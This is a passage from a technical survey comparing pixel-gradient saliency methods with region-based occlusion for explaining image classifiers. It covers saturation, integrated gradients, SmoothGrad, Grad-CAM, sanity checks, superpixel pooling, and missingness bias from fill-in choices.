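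Ancona and colleagues also consider whether the attributions for any set of inputs add up to the drop in the score when the whole set is removed. They prove that neither occlusion nor any of the four gradient-based methods they studied can satisfy this for sets of every size unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per input cannot describe how inputs act in combination. A shallow network they trained to classify film reviews did behave almost linearly, and the methods agreed on it.

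Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is coded as zero, multiplying the gradient by the input gives every black pixel a value of zero. The map will therefore never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network recognises the ball correctly. The multiplication also copies edges from the photograph into the map, which makes the map look sharper even where the gradient has no edges.

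### Saturation, and integrated gradients as the answer to it

The best-known objection to gradients uses a function of one input, f(x) = min(x, 1), evaluated at x = 2. The function rises until x reaches 1 and is flat after that, so the gradient at 2 is zero, which implies that x has no importance. Yet setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so x accounts for the entire output when importance is measured by removal. Sundararajan and colleagues build this function from a single ReLU, as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), so a real network can easily compute it. A beagle detector might respond to fur in this way, with its score reaching a maximum at a small amount of fur and staying there when the photograph shows twice as much.

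Defenders of gradients can reply that zero correctly describes how the model responds to small changes, since no change to x smaller than 1 would affect the output. They are right, but most people who look at a saliency map want to know which evidence supports the label, and the plain gradient doesn't show that when a feature is saturated.

Differentiating the class score before softmax, instead of the probability after it, removes one source of saturation. The derivative of a class probability P with respect to the class's own score is P(1 − P), which is about 0.21 for the beagle at 0.71 but only 0.0001 when P is 0.9999. Flat stretches deeper in the network can still cause saturation.

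Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with those as well. It starts from a baseline image x′, usually black, and brightens it in a straight line until it becomes the photograph. Along the way it averages the gradient, and at the end it multiplies by the distance each input has travelled:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

For min(x, 1) with baseline 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is how much the score drops when x is removed.

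Integrated gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the two outputs:

Σ_i IG_i(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

Software replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the correct value, and they advise users to check the total and add steps if it is off. They also applied the method to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The attributions were concentrated on a few spots that appeared to be lesions. They were positive around the rim of each lesion and negative inside it, which suggests that the network relies on the boundary.

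Integrated gradients needs a baseline image, which brings back much of the difficulty that gradients were supposed to avoid. A pixel that has the same value in the photograph and the baseline gets zero, so a black baseline again gives the black ball no importance. A white baseline would fix this for the ball but give the background zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no recognisable content, but they accept that random noise meets this description as well as a black image does. The method also takes most of its gradients from dimmed copies of the photograph rather than the photograph itself, though none of these copies has a hole in it.

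Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms to justify averaging along a straight line, because they found no experiment that could separate a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or an unnatural test image. They showed that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always gives equal credit to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it supplies four repaired versions.

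Even a sound uniqueness proof would not settle which method to use, because people can reasonably prefer different axioms. With f = min(x₁, x₂), baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, since x₁ is the smaller input all along the path. The Shapley value, which averages each input's effect over every order of switching the inputs on one at a time, gives each ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results somewhat subjective.

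### Noise in the map, and SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps look noisy, with only a vague shape visible. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that the noise comes from sharp local fluctuations in the derivatives. When they changed a photograph in tiny steps into a second one that looked identical to a person, the network classified every image correctly, but the derivatives for one pixel fluctuated sharply. Training optimizes for correct labels, not smooth derivatives, so the gradient at one exact point may reflect little more than a local fluctuation in the score. *Saliency Maps* describes a related weakness. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that a small, deliberately chosen change to an image can move the highlighted pixels elsewhere without changing the prediction.

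SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image:

SG(x) = (1/n) Σ_k ∂S_c/∂x at (x + g_k)

Each g_k is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise, which consists of random values drawn from a bell curve. Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest maps with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. With unlimited copies, the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average score. SmoothGrad would then give the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the classifier, rather than of the classifier itself, with the score averaged over copies that contain plainly visible noise. *AdaptGrad* (2024) adds that the noise pushes some pixels outside the valid range for an image, which introduces new noise into the map.

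Smilkov and colleagues allow that the static may not be an error, because the scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision. If so, smoothing would make the map nicer to look at but less faithful to the network. The team judged its results by eye, on 200 images.

A variant called SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging. If a pixel's derivative is +3 in half of the noisy copies and −3 in the rest, SmoothGrad gives it 0 and the squared version gives it 9. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the variant is not in the original SmoothGrad paper but is the default in the published code. In the benchmark's tests, it did far better than plain SmoothGrad, which was no improvement on a single gradient map. Squaring may help because it also counts how much the derivative varies, since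 the mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance. A pixel can therefore score highly because its derivative is consistently large or because it varies a lot. A pixel of the second kind has a strong effect on the score, but the direction of that effect changes with the pixel's surroundings. Because squaring removes the sign, the map no longer shows whether a pixel raised or lowered the score.

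### Two inputs that cancel

Saturation and noise both have partial remedies. A function that Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, use as an example is harder to deal with:

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)², at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0)

We can think of x₁ and x₂ as the brightness of two neighbouring pixels and f as a crude edge detector. The pixels are equally bright, so there is no edge and the output is 0.

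- **Gradient.** The derivatives are 2(x₁ − x₂) and −2(x₁ − x₂). Both are 0.
- **Integrated gradients.** On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) the two inputs are always equal, so the gradient is 0 at every point and both attributions are 0.
- **Removing one input.** f(0, 1) = 1 and f(1, 0) = 1. The output rises by 1 either way, a score drop of −1.
- **Removing both.** f(0, 0) = 0, so nothing changes.

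All four calculations are correct. The gradient is zero because the output barely responds to small changes. Darkening one pixel by 0.01 raises it by only 0.0001. Integrated gradients also gives zero, because the output is the same at the input and the baseline, which leaves no difference to divide between the pixels. Removing one pixel changes the output, so it would be badly wrong to conclude from the two zeros that f ignores x₁. Removing both pixels leaves the output unchanged, which shows that f depends on the contrast between them, since that contrast stays the same when both go dark.

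The leave-one-out result is also ambiguous, because darkening one pixel creates an edge that was not in the picture. The rise of 1 therefore measures the function's response to this new edge as much as the importance of the original pixel.

Cai and colleagues suspect that this kind of cancellation, or a long saturated stretch, explains why integrated gradients did barely better than chance on one transformer network. Adding noise to the points on the path fixed the problem, and they also suggest averaging over several paths that leave the straight line. However, averaging over paths would not help in their two-input example. The path through (1, 0) gives x₁ an attribution of 1 and x₂ an attribution of −1. The path through (0, 1) reverses the signs, so the average for each input is 0. Any method that is complete and treats the two inputs alike must give 0 to each, because the attributions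 must be equal and sum to 0. Squaring the gradients does help. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, SmoothGrad-Squared gives each input about 0.08, which at least shows that the function uses them.

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops the backward pass at the network's last convolutional layer, before it reaches the pixels. This layer holds a stack of small grids called feature maps, each recording where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid A^k to get a weight α_k, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative totals to zero: L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k). In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the resulting map is 14 by 14 cells, enlarged to the size of the photograph. Such a map can show that the dog's head mattered but not which marks on it. But it separates classes well.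 On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covered only the cat, and Selvaraju and colleagues found it very similar to an occlusion map that had taken far more computation. Grad-CAM can also mislead, as it did on the picture of the dog guarding a book, where it highlighted only the area of the book.

### Does the map depend on the model at all?

By 2018 researchers had proposed many variations on the gradient and had chosen among them largely by how the maps looked. One popular variation, guided backpropagation, also sets negative derivatives to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, which produces crisp outlines. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether such maps would change if the network had learned nothing.

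The model randomisation test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down through 17 blocks of layers, and redrew the map after each step. A map that explains what the network has learned should change greatly. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, but the maps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. A second test used a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes in a handwritten digit, though the network had no way to learn what digits look like.

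Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. Both methods multiply by the input, and the outline of a bird in the input image remained visible after several blocks had been randomized. The correlation between the old and new pixel rankings fell to about zero almost at once when the rankings used signed values, but stayed high when they used absolute values.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the surviving maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that doesn't depend on any classifier, and found them strikingly similar. They traced the resemblance to the structure of convolutional networks. In a network with one layer of 3 by 3 filters, the derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. That pattern is constant across a plain area and changes at an edge, so edges show up in the gradient even when the filter is random.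 *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) warns that other methods may share the tendency of gradient times input to trace edges. For smooth models, any method that satisfies completeness and two other common axioms equals gradient times input plus a remainder.

Later work has weakened the conclusions about particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the model randomisation test depends on the images. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object and both passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods with an unmodified backward pass respond to randomisation, but raised the possibility that random weights make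 the score less smooth and the gradients noisier. Some of the change that counts as a pass could then be added noise.

The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of network, finds that the maps change greatly when random weights replace the trained ones, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. That conclusion is too strong. A program that turned the weights into meaningless dots would also pass, since the dots would change with the weights.

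## The case for regions: pixels matter together, so they should be scored together

A gradient map of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph holds 50,176 scores, one for each pixel. Advocates of regions think the pixel is the wrong unit, whichever method supplies the scores. A single pixel on the beagle's ear is a brown dot that could just as well come from a sofa, and it helps the classifier only together with the pixels around it. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) treats the choice of unit as a central design decision. It keeps an existing rule for computing scores but changes the units to connected light or dark shapes. This gives a different kind of explanation, for instance that a large elongated shape supported the label.

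### Why removing one pixel changes so little

Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so the pixels around a missing one contain most of the same information. Suppose, for example, that the beagle's ear covers 100 pixels, and a classifier outputs 1 if at least 50 of them are visible and 0 otherwise.

- Removing any one pixel leaves 99 visible, so the drop is 0.
- The 100 single drops add up to 0.
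- Removing the whole ear gives a drop of 1.

Someone who removed the pixels one at a time would score each of the ear's 100 pixels at zero and conclude that the ear was irrelevant, even though the output depends only on the ear. More precise measurement would not help, because each of those scores is correct.

Adding up the effects of removing single pixels can also overstate a region's effect. If the output is x₁x₂ and both pixels have the value 1, removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0. The two drops add up to 2, but removing both pixels lowers the output by only 1. Since the sum can be too small or too large, measuring a region's effect by removal requires removing the whole region at once.

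Leave-one-out over regions can also miss evidence that several regions share. If a segmentation program cut the ear into two halves of 50 pixels, for example, hiding either half would not lower the classifier's score.

Redundancy also affects the fill-in. LIME, a method that hides random combinations of superpixels and fits a linear model to the resulting scores, can fill each hidden superpixel with its own mean colour. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) warns that this can undermine the whole procedure for some images and segmentations. A patch of even brown fur, for example, looks much the same when filled with its average brown. Smaller superpixels tend to be more uniform, and if a superpixel is a single pixel, filling it with its mean colour changes nothing.

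### Two senses of "local"

A gradient is local in the sense that it measures the effect of a very small change, but the derivative at one pixel can depend on the whole image. For example, if the score is x_ear · x_body, the derivative with respect to the ear is x_body, so it is 0.9 when the body has the value 0.9 and 0 when the body is hidden. In a deep network, pixels all over the photograph help to decide which ReLUs are active, and the active ReLUs determine the derivative at the ear. That derivative therefore depends on the dog's body, the owner's hands and the background, but it doesn't measure what would happen if the ear changed a lot.

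The 100-pixel ear separates the size of the change from the number of pixels that change:

| Change | One pixel | All 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Very small | 0 | 0 |
| Full removal | 0 | 1 |

Crossing the threshold takes a large change to many of the ear's pixels at once. A large change to one pixel is not enough, and neither is a tiny change to all of them. The gradient is therefore 0 at each of the ear's 100 pixels, and the sum of the gradients is also 0, even though the ear matters.

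The Taylor expansion shows what the joint change adds. If removing a region G lowers each of its input values x_i by d_i, then

f(x) − f(x − d) = Σ_i d_i · ∂f/∂x_i − ½ Σ_i Σ_j d_i d_j · ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j + …

with both i and j running over the inputs in G. Adding up gradients over the region gives the first sum at best. The second has a term for every pair of inputs in the region, and a grey region of 1,000 pixels contains 499,500 such pairs. For x₁x₂ the first sum is 2, the pair takes away 1, and the result is the correct drop of 1. Removing the pixels separately would miss the pair, since one of its members would always be in place.

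Removing a region while the rest of the photograph stays visible captures the combined effect of its pixels, but not how the region interacts with other regions. Testing whether an animal's ear matters more when its muzzle is hidden, for example, requires hiding both. Shapley values address this limitation by covering a much broader set of occlusion patterns than one-at-a-time removal, as *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) points out.

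### What one number per feature cannot represent

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) states the argument for groups mathematically. The paper studies self-attributing neural networks, which predict by adding up contributions from parts of the input, so the contributions account exactly for the output. One example is the network in which Brendel and Bethge found that fingers counted as evidence for a tench. The paper examines how closely such a model can match a target function f* if every part is a single feature.

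Their measure, insertion error, starts from an input of zeros and switches on a set S of features:

InsErr(S) = | f*(x_S) − f*(0) − Σ α_i |, summed over the groups G_i that lie entirely within S

Here x_S is the input with every feature outside S set to zero, and α_i is the contribution of group G_i. In a per-feature model, each group holds one feature. The total insertion error is the sum of the errors over all 2^d subsets of the d features.

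The target in their theorem is a polynomial with two terms, each a product of features, with some features in both. They use linear programming to find a lower bound on the total error, which no choice of per-feature contributions can beat. The smallest case has three features:

p = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, at the input (1, 1, 1)

We can think of x₂ as the dog's muzzle and of x₁ and x₃ as its ears, each of which counts as evidence only next to a muzzle. If we score each feature separately, the lowest total error possible over the eight sets is 2. Contributions of 0, 1 and 0 for x₁, x₂ and x₃ reach that minimum, but they are wrong for two sets. The muzzle alone should give 0 but gets 1, and all three features together should give 2 but get 1. If we score the groups {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃} instead, with a contribution of 1 each, the error is zero for all eight sets.

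You and colleagues computed the bound for up to 20 features and found roughly exponential growth. They conjecture that the trend continues beyond those cases. The exponential part of their fitted curve rises by about 22 per cent with each added feature, while the number of sets doubles, so the average error per set shrinks. With 18 features, assigning every feature a contribution of zero would be wrong on only 127 of 262,144 sets. One of those 127 is the complete input, which people usually want to explain, so the failure is real, but the growth of the total error makes it look more widespread than it is.

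A companion result on deletion is harder to discount. It starts from the complete input and removes sets of features. The function being explained is the product of all the features, so removing any of them reduces the output to zero. When each feature is scored separately, the fitted total error across all sets nearly doubles with each added feature. At 20 features, the average error is about 0.18 per set, where the correct drop is 1 for every set except the empty one. Scoring all the features as one group gives no error.

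Groups can achieve zero error for any polynomial if there is a group for each combination of features that the polynomial multiplies together. Groups that don't match these combinations leave errors. Superpixels can't always match them because superpixels never overlap. In the muzzle and ears example, the muzzle has to belong to two groups, and no way of dividing the three features into separate regions does better than scoring each feature alone. Pairing the muzzle with one ear leaves a total error of 2, and so does putting all three features in one region.

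So the theorem doesn't justify using arbitrary superpixels. It also applies to models built to add up contributions, whereas most attribution methods try to explain an ordinary classifier after training. Ancona and colleagues proved that giving each feature a single number has limits for ordinary classifiers too, but those classifiers don't specify which features to group.

You and colleagues therefore train a model to find these groups. It selects up to 20 groups, each with a fifth of the image's patches, runs an already trained classifier on each group and takes a weighted sum of the outputs. On an annotated version of ImageNet, the model's error rate was 26.7 per cent, compared with 50.1 per cent for Brendel and Bethge's type of network and 9.7 per cent for the unmodified classifier. Learned groups greatly reduced the error, but it remained far above the zero in the theorem. Some of the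 remaining errors may arise because the classifier sees only a fifth of the image at a time.

### Pooling gradients over regions

Defenders of gradients can accept the case for regions without occluding any of the image. They can compute a saliency score for each pixel as usual and then combine the scores within each region.

*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) scores pixels together using integrated gradients. It starts from a function of two pixels that peaks at 1 when both have the value 127. At other points on a grid the function takes random values of at most 0.5, and a smooth surface connects the points. Both pixels are essential at the peak, but integrated gradients sometimes gives one of them zero attribution, because the result depends on the random surface along the path from the baseline. The sum of the two attributions is more reliable, since completeness fixes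 it at the difference between the outputs at the peak and at the baseline.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the picture into segments six times, from fine to coarse, with an algorithm that follows edges. Discard segments smaller than 20 pixels and widen the rest by 5 pixels so that they include their own borders.
2. Compute integrated gradients from a black baseline and from a white one, so that neither dark nor bright pixels automatically get zero.
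3. Find the segment with the highest attribution per unit of area and add it to an empty mask.
4. Repeat with the remaining segments until the mask covers the picture. The order in which the segments joined is the ranking.

To test the ranking, Kapishnikov and colleagues blurred each photograph, restored its sharpness starting with the highest-ranked areas, and recorded the classifier's accuracy as they went. With a ResNet-50, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.728 for XRAI, 0.727 for Grad-CAM and 0.579 for the integrated gradients that XRAI pools. When the curve tracked the probability of the original label instead, Grad-CAM scored slightly higher than XRAI (0.760 against 0.749).

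The improvement from 0.579 to 0.728 is large for a change that leaves the underlying gradients unchanged, though the test favours regions. Its horizontal axis is the size of the compressed image file instead of the area restored, because Kapishnikov and colleagues thought area would unfairly penalise connected regions. Scattered sharp pixels tend to make a larger file than one sharp patch of the same area. The two-pixel argument is also weaker than it seems, because its "region" is the entire input, and completeness does not constrain the sum over a region that is only part of a photograph.

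*SWAG*, by Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, describes a simpler method. It runs guided backpropagation once, takes the largest absolute value over the three colour channels at each pixel, and averages these values within each of about 300 SLIC superpixels. The paper's deletion test blackens pixels in order of importance and measures the area under the curve of the class probability, where lower is better. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, SWAG scored 0.119, against 0.125 for LIME, 0.137 for XRAI and 0.142 for Grad-CAM.

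The unpooled map did far better than any of these, at 0.074, so pooling had made the map worse by this measure. In another test, Hartley and colleagues removed the top-ranked pixels from all the training and test images and trained a new network each time. This time the pooled map did better. The area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, was 0.173 for the pooled map and 0.231 for the unpooled one on photographs of birds, and 0.320 and 0.435 on dogs. A map that ranked pixels by their distance from the centre scored 0.393 on the dogs, better than the unpooled map.

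A plausible explanation is that neighbouring pixels carry redundant information. Scattered black pixels disrupt a network that has already been trained, so deleting pixels this way lowers the probability quickly. But the surrounding pixels remain, and a network trained on such pictures can learn to recover the missing content from them. Deleting a whole superpixel leaves less information from which to recover what is missing.

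SWAG's results also depend heavily on guided backpropagation, the variant whose maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights. When SWAG used plain gradients instead, its deletion score on the ResNet-50 was 0.190, about the same as the 0.188 from pooling the output of an edge detector, so pooling is not enough to make every gradient map informative.

**Stability** is the aim of Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*. Two networks with the same design but different training images can label photographs equally well and still have very different gradient maps. Gong and colleagues replace the derivative of each pixel with the average over its superpixel S:

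g_S = (1/|S|) · Σ_(i in S) ∂f/∂x_i

They prove that this averaging never moves a map further from the map an ideally trained network would have. Within each superpixel, the squared error falls by the number of pixels times the variance of their errors. If the derivatives at two pixels are off by +2 and −2, averaging reduces the squared error from 8 to 0. If both are off by +2, the squared error stays at 8. Averaging therefore removes fluctuations within a superpixel but cannot correct an error its pixels share.

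In experiments on ImageNet and on a collection of smaller pictures, averaging made the maps of separately trained networks much more alike. This helps someone who studies what distinguishes beagles from other dogs, but Gong and colleagues acknowledge that instability is less of a problem for debugging, where the peculiarities of one network matter. Stability is also easy to obtain, since a single region covering the whole photograph satisfies the same guarantee, even though its map can't show which parts of the photograph matter.

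These three ways of pooling measure different quantities. Suppose a region has two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.2, and the score is linear in both, with derivatives of +3 and −3.

- The average derivative is 0, because brightening both pixels equally has no effect on the score.
- The average absolute derivative, as in SWAG, is 3. It shows that the score is sensitive to the region but not in which direction.
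- Integrated gradients from a black baseline add up to 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9, which is the score drop from painting both pixels black.

Before any pixels are removed, the derivatives for the 100-pixel ear are all zero, so averaging them still gives the ear a score of zero. Integrated gradients dims all the pixels together and so crosses the threshold. If we replace the sudden step there with a steep slope, so that gradients exist, each pixel gets a score of 0.01 and the ear gets 1. Pooling helps most when the gradients come from a path that already involves a large joint change.

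Pooling is now routine in some applications. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) averages attribution maps over superpixels or the areas of an anatomical atlas, then ranks the regions in each image to locate misleading cues that a network has learned. Its superpixels come from an edge map averaged over the test images, so every image is divided into the same regions.

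Others doubt that regions should be drawn from the colours of a photograph. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, object that the algorithms used in XRAI and SWAG follow the edges in the picture, whether or not the classifier uses them. They group pixels by the network's internal activations instead. In a photograph of a person beside a car, an edge-based algorithm outlined parts of the person, while the activations of the network, which had no class for people, put the person and the wheels in one segment. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) ranks the effect of segmentation above that of the choice of removal method.

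### How much of removal's advantage comes from grouping?

When an occlusion map does better than a gradient map, the reason could be the larger unit or the larger change.

Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Weighted Superpixels for Interpretability in CNNs*, separated the two by giving gradients and LIME identical superpixels. They added up the absolute gradients in each superpixel, then removed superpixels, most important first, until the network misclassified the picture, so a good ranking needs few removals. The table shows the average percentage of superpixels removed from ImageNet pictures for two networks, and how many pictures LIME ran through the network in each case.

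| Ranking | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.5 | 40.5 |
| Pooled plain gradients | 14.2 | 19.4 |
| Pooled guided backpropagation | 11.4 | 14.9 |
| LIME, 50 runs | 13.1 | 15.8 |
| LIME, 1,000 runs | 6.9 | 8.8 |

When pooled over the same regions that LIME uses, plain gradients achieve about two-thirds to three-quarters of the improvement over a random ranking that LIME achieves with 1,000 runs. Much of LIME's benefit is therefore available without removing any part of the image. Guided backpropagation also falls short of LIME, which with 1,000 runs needs roughly 40 per cent fewer removals than the pooled guided map.

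That gap doesn't cleanly measure what removal adds. LIME hides many combinations of superpixels, so it also captures some of what leave-one-out misses. The test also hides superpixels, which favours a method that learned its ranking by hiding them. Adding up gradients gives large superpixels high scores, while the test counts superpixels regardless of size. Removing the large ones first will therefore look efficient even if the gradients inside them mean little, which may account for part of the gradients' lead over random.

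The benefit of grouping pixels depends on how the groups are chosen and on which test is used. Gong and colleagues compared superpixels with the same number of square patches and random groups of pixels on 200 ImageNet pictures. Their insertion test adds pixels to a blank image, most important first, and a higher score is better. Plain gradients scored 54.2 per cent without grouping, 62.9 with superpixels, 58.0 with squares and 42.9 with random groups, so grouping pixels at random was worse than not grouping them. In the deletion test, where lower is better, superpixels hardly changed the result (13.8 against 14.0), while squares raised it to 21.4. For integrated gradients, superpixels improved insertion from 60.5 to 64.4 but worsened deletion from 11.3 to 13.4.

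In *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023), hiding the superpixels that several methods ranked highest in ImageNet pictures had less effect than hiding random regions. This is probably because a hidden superpixel leaves its outline behind, so the object's shape stays visible, whereas the random regions were smooth blobs that cut across it. When only the chosen regions were left visible, superpixels did best.

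In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on more equal terms, testing 17 maps for a network that recognises AI-generated pictures. They converted every map to scores on the same grid of patches, blurred the patches from the highest score down, and measured how much more the network's output fell than when patches were blurred in random order. On 200 photographs that AI tools had partly edited, this extra drop was 0.135 for a map made by blurring one superpixel at a time, 0.128 for SmoothGrad and 0.119 for integrated gradients. These differences were well within the margin of error. On 60 fully generated pictures, the extra drop was 0.069 for each of the two gradient methods, while the superpixel map's 0.037 was too small to distinguish from zero.

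When both methods used the same unit, removing superpixels one at a time had no clear advantage over gradients. Sliding a patch across the picture did better, scoring 0.176 on the edited photographs and 0.113 on the generated ones, so grouping does not fully explain how well removal works. It is uncertain how far these results apply to dogs, because traces of AI generation can be spread across the whole picture. The test also filled in removed areas with the same blur as the occlusion maps. When Kuturin and colleagues used the mean colour in the test instead, on an earlier version of their detector, the advantage of their superpixel methods changed sign.

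## Does hiding a region measure lost information or a strange input?

The main objection to removal is that covering the beagle's ear both takes the ear out of the photograph and puts an unfamiliar patch in. Either change can lower the beagle score:

score drop = effect of the lost content + effect of the fill-in

The experimenter sees only the combined effect of the lost information and the strange input. The effect of the strange input is called missingness bias. It matters for gradient saliency too, because researchers test gradient maps with deletion curves, which also come from images with parts hidden.

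### Crosswords, mazes and cartons

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, which opens with a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms. Blacking out the owner should show how much a classifier depends on the owner. To test whether this method works, they divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, blacked out more and more of the patches, and recorded how a ResNet-50 labelled the altered images.

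The network mislabeled a photograph of a flatworm as, for example, "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", whether the hidden patches were the most salient, the least salient or chosen at random. A picture covered in scattered black squares looks something like a crossword. When half of each picture in the whole set was hidden at random, the labels fell mostly into a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Labels also changed quickly when the least salient patches were hidden first.

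If hiding part of an image only removed information, the network's wrong labels should stay close in meaning to the correct ones, such as "basset" for a beagle. Jain and colleagues measured this closeness using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. By the time they had hidden a quarter of the image, the ResNet's new labels were little related in meaning to its original ones.

The bias also affected LIME. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps with eight fill-in colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, the maps agreed barely more than random rankings would. They then hid the top-ranked patches to see how soon the label changed. The labels changed at about the same rate whether the patches were ranked by the network's own LIME map, a map from a second ResNet, a map from a different type of network, or at random, so the test could not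 be used to distinguish a real map from a meaningless one.

The results were similar with the dataset's mean colour, random colours and SLIC superpixels, and somewhat milder with very large patches. Most of these experiments hid many patches at once, as LIME and deletion curves do. Leave-one-out hides a single region, which probably causes less bias, but it usually measures a smaller loss too.

*Explaining an image classifier's decisions using generative models*, by Agarwal and Nguyen, found the same pattern with grey masks. Across 100,000 masked pictures, 500 for each of 200 photographs, the labels "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze" were far more common than the other labels. When a program filled the masked regions with plausible scenery instead, the labels were spread almost evenly over the classes.

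Newer networks are not immune. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a vision transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but answered "healthy" when black patches covered other parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without hidden patches:

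bias = Σ_k q_k · log(q_k / p_k)

Here p_k is the share of clean images that the model assigns to class k, and q_k is that share after patches are hidden at random. If the model labels half of the clean scans "tumour" but a tenth of the masked ones, the bias is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

Some of that shift could be legitimate, since hiding patches at random will hide some tumours. But the skew persisted when Sridhar and colleagues avoided the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be. A low value is also weaker evidence than it seems. The formula doesn't account for which scan gets which label, so a model that guessed at random in the right proportions would get a perfect score of zero.

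### Marginal and conditional replacement

Every removal method has to decide what the hidden region might have contained. Let x_V be the visible part of the picture and g a possible content for the hidden region. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, distinguish three ways to compute the prediction without the region:

- **Constant:** f(x_V, b), where b is one fixed filling, such as grey
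- **Marginal:** Σ_g p(g) · f(x_V, g)
- **Conditional:** Σ_g p(g | x_V) · f(x_V, g)

Marginal replacement weights each possible fill for the hidden region by how common it is across images, while conditional replacement weights it by how likely it is given the visible part of the image.

Prediction difference analysis is conditional, and in the earlier example it gave the beagle's ear a value of 0.11. The classifier gave "beagle" 0.70 with a floppy ear and 0.20 with a pricked one. Suppose that, over all photographs, the same patch shows a floppy ear 5 per cent of the time, a pricked ear 5 per cent, and grass, wall or sky the other 90 per cent. If the classifier gives "beagle" 0.45 when scenery covers the ear, the marginal prediction is 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.45 = 0.45. The ear's value is then 0.71 − 0.45 = 0.26.

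The 0.26 includes the classifier's reaction to a dog with a piece of wall where its ear should be. Conditional replacement avoids such pictures, but the 0.11 it produces leaves out anything about the ear that the rest of the dog already suggests. The method also needs a good model of what photographs look like, which is much harder to obtain than a stock of patches from other pictures.

Sarpong and Commey treat occlusion as a rough estimate of the Shapley value and say it is unbiased when the hidden patch is independent of the rest of the picture. Neighbouring patches of a photograph are rarely independent. Even if they were, the estimate could still be biased for a classifier that combines regions. In the earlier example of x₁x₂, leave-one-out gives each input 1, while the Shapley value gives each ½.

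### What each fill-in can add or leak

A fill-in can go wrong by adding evidence that was not in the picture or by letting some of the hidden evidence through.

| Fill-in | What it can add | What it can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | Edges and patterns typical of other classes | The outline of the hidden region |
| Blur | Soft areas in a sharp photograph | Colours and coarse shapes |
| Another picture's pixels | Evidence for another class | The outline, where the two pictures meet |
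| Inpainting from the surroundings | Smears, or copied parts of nearby objects | Whatever the surroundings reveal |
| Diffusion model | Realistic new objects | The usual content of such a scene |

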